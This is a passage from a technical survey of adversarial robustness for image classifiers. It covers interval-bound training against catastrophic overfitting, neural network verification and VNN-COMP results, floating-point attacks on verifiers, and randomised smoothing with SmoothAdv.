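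Researchers still disagree about the cause of the collapse, though several have found early signs. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before the collapse, a few abnormal examples appear whose loss falls under an attack meant to raise it. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from their running average to their collapsed values. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by 69 to 77%. Minimising the training loss by gradient descent therefore does little to reverse the collapse.

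Noise prevents the problem only at smaller ε. In the experiments described below, N-FGSM averaged 7.13% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, with very large variation between runs, and 0.23% at 24/255.

### How narrow intervals prevent the collapse

Any sound bound accounts for the dip in the one-pixel example. However loose the bound is, its lower limit on the margin is at most −1, so with two classes the bound loss is at least 1.31, compared with 0.31 at the FGSM point. The bound loss can fall below 1.31 only if the dip becomes shallower.

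This argument applies directly only when the bound has enough weight to become fairly tight, but a much smaller weight is often enough to help. De Palma and colleagues, studying certified training as an empirical defence, first observed that training against stronger attacks also narrows the intervals. On a seven-layer network at ε = 24/255, the IBP loss was about 3.3 million after N-FGSM training, 213,000 after five-step PGD (PGD-5) and 26,000 after ten-step PGD (PGD-10). They attribute this to local linearity. A network that is nearly linear around each image has no nearby weak spots that an attack would miss, and its intervals also tend to be narrower. They then tested whether narrowing the intervals directly would give single-step training the same protection.

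When PreActResNet18 (an 18-layer residual network) was trained on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs with FGSM alone, training collapsed about halfway through at 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. Adding MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP or a new penalty called ForwAbs prevented the collapse at both radii. De Palma and colleagues searched for the smallest successful coefficients on the test images, so the experiment shows that suitable values exist, but not how reliably a practitioner would find them.

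The standard recipes for certified training offer independent evidence, because most of them use a one-step attack with a step of ten times ε. When De Palma and colleagues trained CNN-7 on that attack alone, AutoAttack accuracy was 0% on both CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and MNIST at 0.3. The best published networks trained with both the attack and an interval bound reached 36.50% and 94.02%, respectively. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, training on the attack alone reached 74.46%, compared with 69.33% for the published hybrids.

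### Why MTL-IBP becomes unstable on deep networks

MTL-IBP adds the bound loss to the attack loss, and Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two. They perform almost identically on the shallow networks common in certified training, but differently on PreActResNet18, because interval widths grow with depth. At initialisation, with ε = 24/255, the average IBP loss was 2.2 × 10¹⁶ on PreActResNet18, compared with 867,000 on CNN-7.

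The table shows the effect of this on each mixture if the attack loss is 2. It uses the coefficients that De Palma and colleagues chose for this network on CIFAR-10, α = 10⁻⁸ for MTL-IBP and α = 0.02 for Exp-IBP.

| Bound loss | MTL-IBP loss | Exp-IBP loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 220,000,002 | 4.2 |
| 10⁹ | 12 | 3.0 |
| 10³ | 2.00001 | 2.3 |

With MTL-IBP, the bound loss dominates the total loss at the start of training and contributes almost nothing once it has fallen to 1,000, which is still far too large to certify an image. A larger α would make the bound loss contribute more later but dominate even more at the start. With Exp-IBP, a tenfold fall in the bound loss always lowers the total by about 4.5%, whether the bound loss starts at 10¹⁶ or at 100.

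Raising α and the radius for the bound gradually over the first 25 epochs helps MTL-IBP. In a test at 8/255 that aimed for the tightest possible bounds, this cut MTL-IBP's lowest bound loss from 44.5 to 9.9. Even so, plain IBP could certify the resulting network on almost none of the images, while the figure for Exp-IBP was close to 20%.

The instability can also cause the failure that the bound is meant to prevent. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, N-FGSM alone was stable at 12/255, but adding MTL-IBP made some runs collapse. De Palma and colleagues had tuned MTL-IBP's α to 2.75 × 10⁻¹⁵ there, and they left the method out of their later experiments.

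### ForwAbs: a penalty from one extra pass

IBP needs the equivalent of two forward passes, which is a substantial addition when the attack takes only one step. ForwAbs, short for "forward pass in absolute value", needs one. It starts from the width of each neuron's interval, meaning the upper limit minus the lower limit. As in IBP, an affine layer multiplies the widths by |W|, and a ReLU can only leave a width unchanged or shrink it. Ignoring the ReLUs therefore gives an upper bound on every width:

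w₁ = 2ε · |W₁| · **1**
wₖ = |Wₖ| · wₖ₋₁ for each later layer k
ForwAbs loss = attack loss + λ · (sum of the entries of wₙ)

Here **1** is a vector of ones, n is the last layer and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

For the toy network, ε is 0.5 and the first layer's weights are (1, −1) and (1, 1). ForwAbs gives each hidden unit a width of 2 × 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 2. The last layer adds the two units, so the output width is 2 + 2 = 4. The true margin runs from 0.5 to 2.5, a width of 2. IBP also gives 4, because both ReLUs stay on throughout the perturbation set. At the input (0, 0), the ReLUs cut off half of each interval. The true width is then 1 and the IBP width is 2, but ForwAbs still gives 4.

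The penalty depends on the weights and ε but not on the image, so one pass can serve a whole batch. Batch normalisation makes the scaling depend on the batch, but it is still the same for every image in that batch. The penalty doesn't use the label either, so it limits how far the outputs can move without favouring the right answer, and the attack loss has to train the network to favour that answer. The product of absolute weights also caps the slope of each output with respect to each pixel everywhere in the input space, which limits how much the slope can change from one point to another.

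When λ was chosen to make the intervals as narrow as possible, ForwAbs reduced the IBP loss on PreActResNet18 to roughly the level MTL-IBP reached. A strong ordinary penalty on weight size did not, so the effect comes from how the weights combine across layers.

However, λ is hard to set. The output width grows so quickly with depth that, on CIFAR-10 with the short schedule, the chosen coefficients ranged from around 10⁻²⁴ for PreActResNet18 to 10⁻⁸ for a five-layer network. When De Palma and colleagues first tuned ForwAbs on the five-layer network, they searched only large values and picked 10, which gave poor robustness to attack at every radius.

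### Gains on shallow networks and large perturbations

In the main experiments, De Palma and colleagues added these losses to N-FGSM. The table gives each network's IBP loss before training and its AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 24/255 with the 30-epoch schedule, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Initial IBP loss | Exp-IBP (%) | ForwAbs (%) | PGD-5 (%) | PGD-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
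| PreActResNet18 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 13.67 | 12.92 | 12.39 | 15.83 |
| CNN-7 | 867,000 | 14.50 | 14.98 | 13.29 | 16.03 |
| CNN-5 | 11,100 | 15.26 | 14.36 | 12.94 | 15.28 |

Exp-IBP does better when the network is shallower and its intervals start out narrower. On CNN-5 it matches PGD-10 and clearly beats N-FGSM, even though N-FGSM doesn't collapse there. On PreActResNet18 its lead over PGD-5 is only about one standard deviation.

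Preventing the collapse also reduces robustness at smaller radii. De Palma and colleagues tuned the coefficients at 24/255 and reused them at other radii, which sharply reduced robustness at 12/255 on PreActResNet18. Separate tuning would avoid some of that loss. On CIFAR-100, all three losses prevented the collapse, but ELLE, a method that penalises departures from local linearity, was clearly more robust at every radius. On CIFAR-10, the interval methods matched or beat ELLE at 20/255 and above.

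A simpler remedy is to test the network with PGD after every epoch and keep the best version. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255, this raised N-FGSM's average from 10.34% to 12.80%. The final Exp-IBP networks averaged 15.88%, although the error bars overlap slightly. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, N-FGSM with early stopping reached 4.34%, at least as good as either Exp-IBP or ForwAbs.

### Results with a long training schedule

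The most favourable setting for interval bounds is the 160-epoch schedule from certified training, which raises ε slowly. De Palma and colleagues trained CNN-7 five times with each method. Each cell below gives AutoAttack accuracy with its 95% confidence interval, then standard accuracy in brackets, all in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
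|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 29.43 ± 0.96 (39.4) | 21.72 ± 0.68 (31.7) | 16.73 ± 0.43 (23.5) | 3.78 ± 0.16 (7.3) |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44 ± 0.25 (76.3) | 20.72 ± 1.54 (31.3) | 14.79 ± 1.61 (23.0) | 3.25 ± 0.44 (6.9) |
| ForwAbs | 37.92 ± 0.08 (74.3) | 17.61 ± 0.38 (46.5) | 14.39 ± 0.16 (30.2) | 4.31 ± 0.05 (16.9) |
| N-FGSM | 37.76 ± 0.30 (77.3) | 7.13 ± 11.43 (62.4) | 0.23 ± 0.64 (57.5) | 0.02 ± 0.06 (29.1) |
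| PGD-5 | 37.32 ± 0.71 (79.8) | 18.19 ± 0.32 (64.1) | 11.47 ± 0.29 (49.3) | 5.52 ± 0.18 (28.5) |
| PGD-10 | 40.14 ± 0.65 (77.1) | 21.13 ± 0.60 (58.4) | 15.14 ± 0.46 (40.0) | 6.15 ± 0.16 (23.6) |

Pure IBP, which uses no attack, has the highest average on CIFAR-10 at both larger radii. Its lead over PGD-10 is within the error bars at 16/255 (0.59 points) but not at 24/255 (1.59 points). The gap between Exp-IBP and PGD-10 is within the error bars at both radii. Replacing N-FGSM with PGD-5 in Exp-IBP raised its average at 24/255 to 16.45%, about level with IBP.

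IBP's 1.6-point lead in robustness at 24/255 comes with much lower clean accuracy. It classifies 23.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 40.0% for PGD-10 and 10% for random guessing. Few applications would accept that trade. However, the IBP network has a robustness proof for nearly every image on which it withstands AutoAttack, since IBP alone certifies 16.56% of the test images.

At 8/255, the radius most papers use, PGD-10 beats Exp-IBP by 1.70 points, well outside the error bars. Exp-IBP has small but statistically clear leads over PGD-5 and N-FGSM, but its standard accuracy is 3.5 points lower than PGD-5's and 1 point lower than N-FGSM's. ForwAbs and N-FGSM are within error of each other. Exp-IBP achieves its gain with a small α of 0.005. Its IBP loss ends at about 49,000, roughly a fortieth of N-FGSM's but still far too large to certify any image.

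On CIFAR-100, every interval method performs clearly worse than both forms of PGD training. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes.

### Training time

De Palma and colleagues timed each method on the same Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. ForwAbs added little to the runtime of N-FGSM. Exp-IBP and MTL-IBP were slightly faster than PGD-5, and PGD-10 took almost twice as long as PGD-5. Exp-IBP needs about four forward and four backward passes, while PGD-5 needs six of each, so we would expect a larger speedup from the pass counts alone.

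At 24/255 on CIFAR-10, both Exp-IBP and ForwAbs are therefore faster and more robust than PGD-5. With the long schedule, IBP also outperformed PGD-10 while using less computation per epoch. Interval bounds are less useful at 8/255, because N-FGSM is already stable on CNN-7 and Exp-IBP needs roughly twice as many passes to gain 0.7 points over it.

### The older view of certified training

Researchers had generally assumed that certified training makes networks less robust to real attacks. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) supported this by comparing adversarial training with four certified methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, adversarial training had 62.2% AutoAttack accuracy, while the best certified method had 57.3% and about 17 points less standard accuracy. The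 gap was wider when the attacker was limited by the total (Euclidean) size of the change instead of the change per pixel.

They tie the gap to uncertain ReLUs, which became more common with a larger ε and with classes that lie closer together.

Their appendix contains exceptions. On MNIST with a per-pixel limit, IBP with a short schedule was more robust than adversarial training at all four radii. On CIFAR-10 it trailed by 9.8 points at 2/255 and 7.9 at 4/255, but led at 8/255, with 32.5% against 30.2%. That lead probably reflects a weak baseline. De Palma and colleagues point out that the two methods used different schedules and optimisers, and that plain N-FGSM reaches 37.76% on CNN-7.

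The newer results therefore narrow the older conclusion without overturning it. De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested losses built entirely from bounds, and at 8/255 pure IBP still trails PGD-10 by more than 10 points in the table above. Most of that gap disappears when training combines an attack with a small weight on the bound and is tuned for AutoAttack accuracy. On CIFAR-10, training on bounds alone does better only at radii so large that no method keeps much standard accuracy.

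### Other remedies in 2025 and 2026

Most recent work on catastrophic overfitting uses methods other than interval bounds. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a single-step attack that needs no noise. Training with this attack gave a wide 28-layer network 62.12% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, compared with 59.81% for N-FGSM.

Pan's method adds two terms to the loss that keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together, and it maintains a running average of the weights. If accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best, the trainer replaces the current weights with the average. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, two of four runs collapsed without this reset and none of four collapsed with it. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, about the same as multi-step PGD training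 at 50.49%, and took 1.05 hours each, against about two for PGD. Pan calculates that the true collapse rate with the reset could still be as high as 53%, because there were only four runs.

Pan and Yao's benchmark leaves out the interval methods Exp-IBP and ForwAbs. It does include ELLE, which averaged only 32.46% and varied hugely between runs. Adding ForwAbs would show whether a penalty on interval widths can compete at 8/255 on a modern residual network. Interval bounds have done best at radii of 16/255 and above, where the newer methods would need a separate test.

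## Certifying the trained network and what the certificate covers

After training, a verifier uses the finished weights to check the test images one at a time and produce the certificates. Training alone provides no certificates, even when the loss contains an interval bound.

### From attack to proof

For one image with a known label, the usual procedure is:

1. Run the network on the unperturbed image. If the answer is wrong, the image counts as a failure and there is nothing to prove.
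2. Attack the image, usually with PGD. If the attack finds a misclassified image in the perturbation set, the original is broken and the verifier stops.
3. Compute cheap lower bounds on the margin over the whole perturbation set, first with IBP and then with CROWN. A positive bound proves the image robust.
4. Run branch and bound on whatever is left, until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or time runs out.

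Each correctly classified image ends as broken, proved or undecided. Attacking first stops the verifier from spending minutes on a proof that doesn't exist.

SuperSimple, a baseline entry in the 2026 VNN-COMP contest, performs only steps 2 and 3. Ladner and colleagues report that it settled 1,551 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164. SuperSimple found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. The comparison is a little unfair to low-compute bounds, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and some benchmarks leave out problems that CROWN settles easily.

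Certifying networks from hybrid training depends heavily on step 4. One benchmark for networks trained with MTL-IBP has 60 images, selected to include many slow cases. SuperSimple found adversarial examples for 11 images and proved none robust. α,β-CROWN also found them for 11, proved 27 robust and left 22 undecided.

### Branch and bound on the toy network

Branch and bound splits the verification problem into smaller parts, on which the bounds are tighter. For the toy network's input (1, 0) with ε = 0.5, IBP gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin, although the true minimum is 0.5. Suppose the verifier splits the range of x₂ in half. On the upper half, where x₂ runs from 0 to 0.5, h₁ is at least 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and h₂ is at least 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, which raises the bound on the margin to 0. By symmetry, the lower half gives the same bound.

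A lower bound of 0 on the margin still allows a tie, so the verifier splits each half again. With x₂ between 0.25 and 0.5, the lower limits on h₁ and h₂ are 0 and 0.75. With x₂ between 0 and 0.25, they are 0.25 and 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 0.25 on both pieces and, by symmetry, on the two pieces where x₂ is negative. Since the four pieces cover the whole perturbation set, this proves that no perturbation in the set changes the prediction.

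The result depends on which input range is cut. Halving the range of x₁ instead verifies the upper half, with a bound of 0.5, but leaves the lower half unverified, with a bound of −0.5. Cutting inputs is impractical for images, because halving the range of each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values would give 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so verifiers for image networks usually split on ReLUs.

Certifying the toy network at the input (0, 0) with ε = 0.2 requires a ReLU split. The margin there is −0.5, so the network predicts the second class, which leads by 0.5 − h₁ − h₂. Its true smallest lead over the perturbation set is 0.1. Both ReLUs have inputs between −0.4 and 0.4, and CROWN's upper line for such a ReLU is half its input plus 0.2. The two lines add up to x₁ + 0.4, which can reach 0.6, so CROWN's lower bound on the lead is −0.1. Better slopes for the lower lines can't improve this bound, because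 it uses only the upper lines.

| Case | CROWN's bound on the lead |
|---|---|
| No split | −0.1 |
| h₁ off | 0.1 |
| h₁ on | −0.1 |
| h₁ on, h₂ off | 0.1 |
| h₁ on, h₂ on | 0.1 |

When h₁ is off, it contributes nothing, and the bound is high enough. When h₁ is on, the line for h₂ is still too loose, so the verifier splits on h₂ as well. The three cases with positive bounds (h₁ off, only h₁ on, both on) cover every possibility. This example needed five bounds, but n uncertain ReLUs can produce 2ⁿ cases.

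α,β-CROWN gets its name from two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten such bounds. Any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below the ReLU function, and α stands for the slopes, which the program tunes by gradient ascent. β handles the splits. Each split adds an inequality, such as "the input of h₁ is at most 0", and the program adds a nonnegative multiple of that inequality to its linear bound. Every permitted value of α and β gives a valid bound, so the program can stop tuning at any time without risking a false proof. It also adds cutting planes, which are further inequalities that tighten the relaxation, and on small networks it can use a mixed-integer solver.

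### Unsound losses and sound certificates

The losses used in hybrid training can fall below the worst-case loss, so they are not sound bounds. Kaulen and colleagues call SABR's loss unsound.

The certificate's validity does not depend on how the network was trained. The verifier needs the weights, the image, the label and ε, and its bounds hold over the whole perturbation set, whatever the training loss covered. The argument for its soundness uses only the arithmetic of the layers, so it would apply equally to a network with random weights or an unknown history. If training goes badly, the verifier finds fewer proofs, but each one is still valid. The certificates De Palma obtained for 1.2% of images on an adversarially trained network are as valid as those for 64% of images on the student distilled from it.

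Researchers can therefore choose α, λ or a teacher by trial and error without risking a false certificate. Choosing them on the test images biases the certified accuracy upwards, but the individual proofs remain valid.

### What a certificate proves

A certificate covers the perturbation set of one image, for one way of measuring change, one ε and one set of weights.

The certificate for one image does not carry over to other images, however similar. A certified accuracy of 64% on 10,000 test images estimates how often the verifier will succeed on new ones, and sampling alone makes that estimate uncertain by about 0.9 percentage points either way. With 500 images, the uncertainty is about 4 points. Both figures are valid only if new images come from the same source as the test set, which is often untrue once a network is in use.

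The proof also does not cover larger changes. A certificate at 2/255 does not rule out an attack at 3/255, such as brightening the whole photograph by three steps. A certificate for small changes to every pixel gives little protection against an attacker who changes a few pixels a lot. It guarantees protection against every change of Euclidean size up to ε, but not against every larger one, although the corners of the perturbation set for a CIFAR-10 image are about 55ε away.

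A verifier can handle other kinds of change if someone describes them as a set of inputs. One VNN-COMP benchmark covers tiny camera movements, for example of a hundredth of a millimetre, by giving the range of values each pixel takes as the camera moves. It is hard to define a set that contains the changes people care about and is still small enough to verify.

### Certificates for live inputs

On a test set the label is known, so a certificate can prove that the network is both stable and correct. After deployment the label is unknown, so the verifier checks the network's own prediction instead. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) defines robustness this way. Such a certificate proves that the prediction would stay the same, whether or not it is right. For example, if the toy network's input (0, 0) really belongs to the first class,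 the proof at that point establishes that the network is wrong everywhere in the perturbation set.

Stability is still useful against an attacker. Suppose an attacker made the input x′ by changing an original x by at most ε per pixel. Then x also lies within ε of x′. If the verifier proves that the prediction is constant within ε of x′, the network gives the same prediction for x, so the attack did not change the prediction.

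An attacker can, however, move an input to a point where the network still answers correctly but cannot be certified. The toy network is robust at (1, 0) with ε = 0.5, and an attacker may move that input to (0.5, 0), where the margin is 0.5. The perturbation set around (0.5, 0) includes (0, 0), where the margin is −0.5, so the network cannot be certified at (0.5, 0). For a live check to certify every input the attacker could send, the network must be robust out to 2ε around the original image. A system that rejects uncertified inputs may therefore reject many attacked images whose originals are counted as certified in the test-set figure at ε.

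Branch and bound can also take minutes per input, which is too slow for most live systems. If a system uses another model for uncertified inputs, the final answer depends on both models and needs its own proof.

### Images between AutoAttack and certified accuracy

An image that survives AutoAttack but has no proof of robustness may be robust, or it may have a counterexample that no attack has found.

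SoundnessBench, another VNN-COMP benchmark, uses networks trained to have hidden counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. SuperSimple's PGD attack found none in 60 problems, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Because these networks are artificial, the result doesn't show how common such counterexamples are in ordinary ones.

The number of undecided images depends on the network as well as the verifier. The table shows the results on the 10,000 test images for four of the MTL-IBP networks used for the hard benchmark. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The "broken" column is the total minus the other three columns, assuming that every timeout was on a correctly classified image.

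| Network | Misclassified (%) | Broken (%) | Proved (%) | Undecided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, CNN-7 | 16.46 | 10.92 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider CNN-7 | 14.63 | 10.76 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN-7 | 42.81 | 20.36 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, CNN-7 | 58.79 | 11.04 | 27.81 | 2.36 |

At 2/255, the standard CNN-7 has a certified accuracy almost 6 points higher than the wider network's, but either network could be more robust. True robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the standard network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. The wider network classifies more clean images correctly. A faster verifier could reverse their ranking by certified accuracy without any change to either network.

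### Veriphi

The verifier in *Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) attacks each image before trying to certify it. By default, it runs FGSM and an iterated version of it for up to 10 seconds. If neither finds an adversarial example, it computes CROWN-type bounds on a GPU and accepts the image if the lower bound on the correct class's score exceeds the upper bound on every other score. This test is looser than bounding each difference between scores directly, as Gowal and colleagues did, so it misses some proofs.

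On 512 MNIST images at ε = 0.1, Deshmukh and colleagues report an average of 0.22 seconds per image, compared with 1.21 seconds for bounds alone. They attribute the speedup to the attack, which broke 40% of the images in about 0.08 seconds each. If all images take about equally long to bound, skipping the bounds on 40% of them would leave an average of 0.6 × 1.21 + 0.08 = 0.81 seconds. That would be a speedup of only 1.5 times, so something else must account for the rest.

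Their main claim is that, on complex data, adversarial training produces networks that are more certifiable than those trained with IBP. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.006, they certified 67% of images for a network trained with PGD and 1% for one trained with IBP. De Palma and *CTBENCH* found the opposite. The comparison is also uneven, because the PGD network was trained at 8/255 and the IBP network at 2/255. Both are small recursive networks with no convolutions.

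The MNIST figures raise a more basic doubt.

| Training | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.04 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.08 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, verified (%) | 18 | 47 | 77 | 78 | 75 |
| PGD, verified (%) | 30 | 43 | 63 | 65 | 60 |

A proof at ε = 0.08 is also a proof at 0.01, because the smaller perturbation set lies inside the larger one. The certified share for a single network therefore can't rise from 18% to 78% as ε grows, and random sampling of 512 images can't explain a jump of that size. The columns may come from different networks. The 94% verified share on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.001 would be a remarkably high standard accuracy for such a small network. Deshmukh and colleagues don't report standard accuracy, so their figures may count stable predictions even when they are wrong.

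They also tested a network with 105.8 million parameters that plans cargo loading for Airbus's Beluga aircraft. The verifier certified four of ten problems and broke the other six, taking 2.6 seconds on average. The bounds can therefore be computed at this scale, although ten problems are too few to say much about the network.

### The state of verifiers in VNN-COMP 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. By 2026 the competition had grown to 11 teams and 24 benchmarks, which ranged from image classifiers to aircraft collision avoidance and power grids.

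α,β-CROWN, which also had the highest score at VNN-COMP (2021), scored 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the 2026 main track. Second, with 2,278.6, was Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems and received no penalties. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, was a distant third with 1,813.6.

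α,β-CROWN received one penalty, on SoundnessBench. Ladner and colleagues count wrong answers together with missing counterexamples, so this needn't have been a false proof. Other tools did worse, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such cases.

The contest catches a false proof only when another tool produces a valid counterexample. ACT, which finished tenth, reported proofs for all 200 problems on small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's result may be a real advance, but the tool had ten penalised answers on other benchmarks. A false proof on this benchmark would probably go unnoticed, because its designers had already removed the images that a strong PGD attack could break. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to require each tool to output its proofs in a form that another program can check.

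The 2026 organisers tightened the check on counterexamples. Earlier contests accepted inputs slightly outside the perturbation set, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. A counterexample must now lie exactly inside the set, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool keeps its points, but the result doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof.

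### Rounding errors and the deployed network

Those tolerances exist because computers round. The proofs described so far assume exact arithmetic, while both the verifier and the network usually run on 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. Jia and Rinard showed that an attacker can exploit the difference. They trained networks with PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used MIPVerify, an exact verifier that relies on a commercial mixed-integer solver. Their attack has three steps:

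1. Dim a natural image until the verifier only just certifies it, so that dimming it by another ten-millionth would lose the certificate.
2. Use the verifier to find the image in the perturbation set with the smallest margin, which is now almost zero.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to small patches of that image, keeping those that lower the margin, until rounding pushes it below zero.

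The result is an image that the verifier had ruled out. Jia and Rinard tried five ways of computing a convolution on processors and graphics cards, and each needs its own search because it rounds differently. They also prove that images with an arbitrarily small positive worst-case margin exist for any continuous network that is robust somewhere and doesn't give every input the same class. When they also designed the network, they could make CROWN give wrong results too.

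In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also attacked the verifier through the network. They exploited rounding errors to build networks whose real robustness differs from what an exact verifier computes.

Verifiers based on bounds can guard against their own rounding errors by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The PyRAT team states that its tool is sound under rounding when it runs on a CPU. The α,β-CROWN team gives no such assurance in its contest entry.

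Even a flawless verifier can certify a different function from the one that runs in practice, because of rounding. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Starting from 16,777,216, adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Someone could hide such a sum in a network so that it has no effect in exact arithmetic but swaps the classes on hardware that adds in a particular order. A sound verifier's certificate would then hold for the exact network but not for the deployed one.

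Rounding error is a small risk for an ordinary network and a natural photograph, because the worst-case margin is rarely that close to zero. It matters more when an attacker can choose the original image, and most when the network comes from someone untrusted. Jia and Rinard argue that adjusting tolerances can't solve the problem. They recommend modelling the rounding of both the verifier and the deployed network, or using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point numbers. But quantising a network after certification changes the function it computes, so the verifier has to run again on the quantised version.

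## Randomised smoothing and Lipschitz limits combined with adversarial training

The verifiers described so far become too loose or too slow on large networks. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box, and Lipschitz limits avoid it by building a cap on sensitivity into the architecture. Most certificates of these two kinds cover input changes up to a given Euclidean size (the ℓ2 norm), while most attack tests allow each pixel to change by up to 8/255 (the ℓ∞ norm).

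### A vote over noisy copies

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the analysis that most later work uses. Their method makes many copies of an image and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the underlying network, called the base classifier, predicts most often for these copies.

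Suppose that the base classifier returns the majority class with probability p. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, so some copies cross into another class. Cohen and colleagues show that the worst possible base classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. In that case the probability falls to

p(δ) = Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ / σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean size of the shift, Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The majority class wins as long as p(δ) exceeds ½, which gives the certified radius

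R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16. An attack half that size leaves the majority class with at least about 88% of the vote. The guarantee holds for any base classifier, and no larger radius would hold for every classifier with the same p.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class.
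2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many fall in that class.
3. Compute a lower limit on p from the count, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true p is smaller.
4. If the limit exceeds ½, return the class and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is about 0.989 and the radius drops slightly, to 1.145. If 990 out of 1,000 agree, the radius is only about 0.99. Even if all 100,000 agree, the limit is 0.99993, so no image can get a radius above about 3.8σ. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false, so a test set of 10,000 images may contain up to ten false certificates on average.

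Certifying one CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer network took 15 seconds on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, and one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the image. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images.

The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. At σ = 0.5, the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical Euclidean size of 28, so the base classifier has to train on noisy images. A larger σ allows larger certified radii but hides more of the image, and standard accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.

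### What a Euclidean radius covers per pixel

If every one of d pixel values changes by ε, the Euclidean size of the change is ε√d. A certificate of radius R therefore covers every per-pixel change up to

ε = R / √d

For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is √3,072, or about 55.4, so the radius of 1.16 covers only 5.4/255 per pixel, which is below the usual 8/255. Covering 8/255 takes a radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 requires at least 99.975% of the noisy copies to agree. On a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, √d is 388 and the same radius of 1.16 covers 0.76/255.

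### SmoothAdv: attacking the vote during training

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training. Its method, SmoothAdv, attacks the smoothed classifier during training and gave noticeably larger certificates than ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier.

The attack looks for an image x′ near x that maximises

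−ln( average over noise of F_y(x′ + noise) )

where F_y is the probability that the base classifier gives the correct class. Averaging the logarithms instead looks similar but gives a poor attack. Suppose two noisy copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. Pushing the 0.01 down to 0.0001 doubles the average of the two separate losses, from 2.3 to 4.6, but lowers the average probability only from 0.5 to 0.495. An attack on the average loss would waste its effort on copies that the classifier already gets wrong.

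For each image, a training step runs as follows:

1. Draw m noise patterns, with m between 1 and 8.
2. Take up to ten attack steps on x′, estimating the gradient each time from the same m noisy copies.
3. Add the same m patterns to the final x′ and update the weights on those copies.

With m = 8 and ten attack steps, an update takes 88 forward and 88 backward passes, eight times as many as ten-step adversarial training. Certification uses Cohen and colleagues' procedure unchanged, so the gains come entirely from a better base classifier.

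The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the best model chosen separately for each radius. "Extra data" means pre-training on ImageNet, additional unlabelled images, or both.

| Euclidean radius | Cohen and colleagues (%) | SmoothAdv (%) | SmoothAdv with extra data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 | 81 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 | 63 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 | 40 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 29 | 30 |
| 1.75 | 10 | 24 | 25 |
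| 2.0 | 7 | 18 | 19 |

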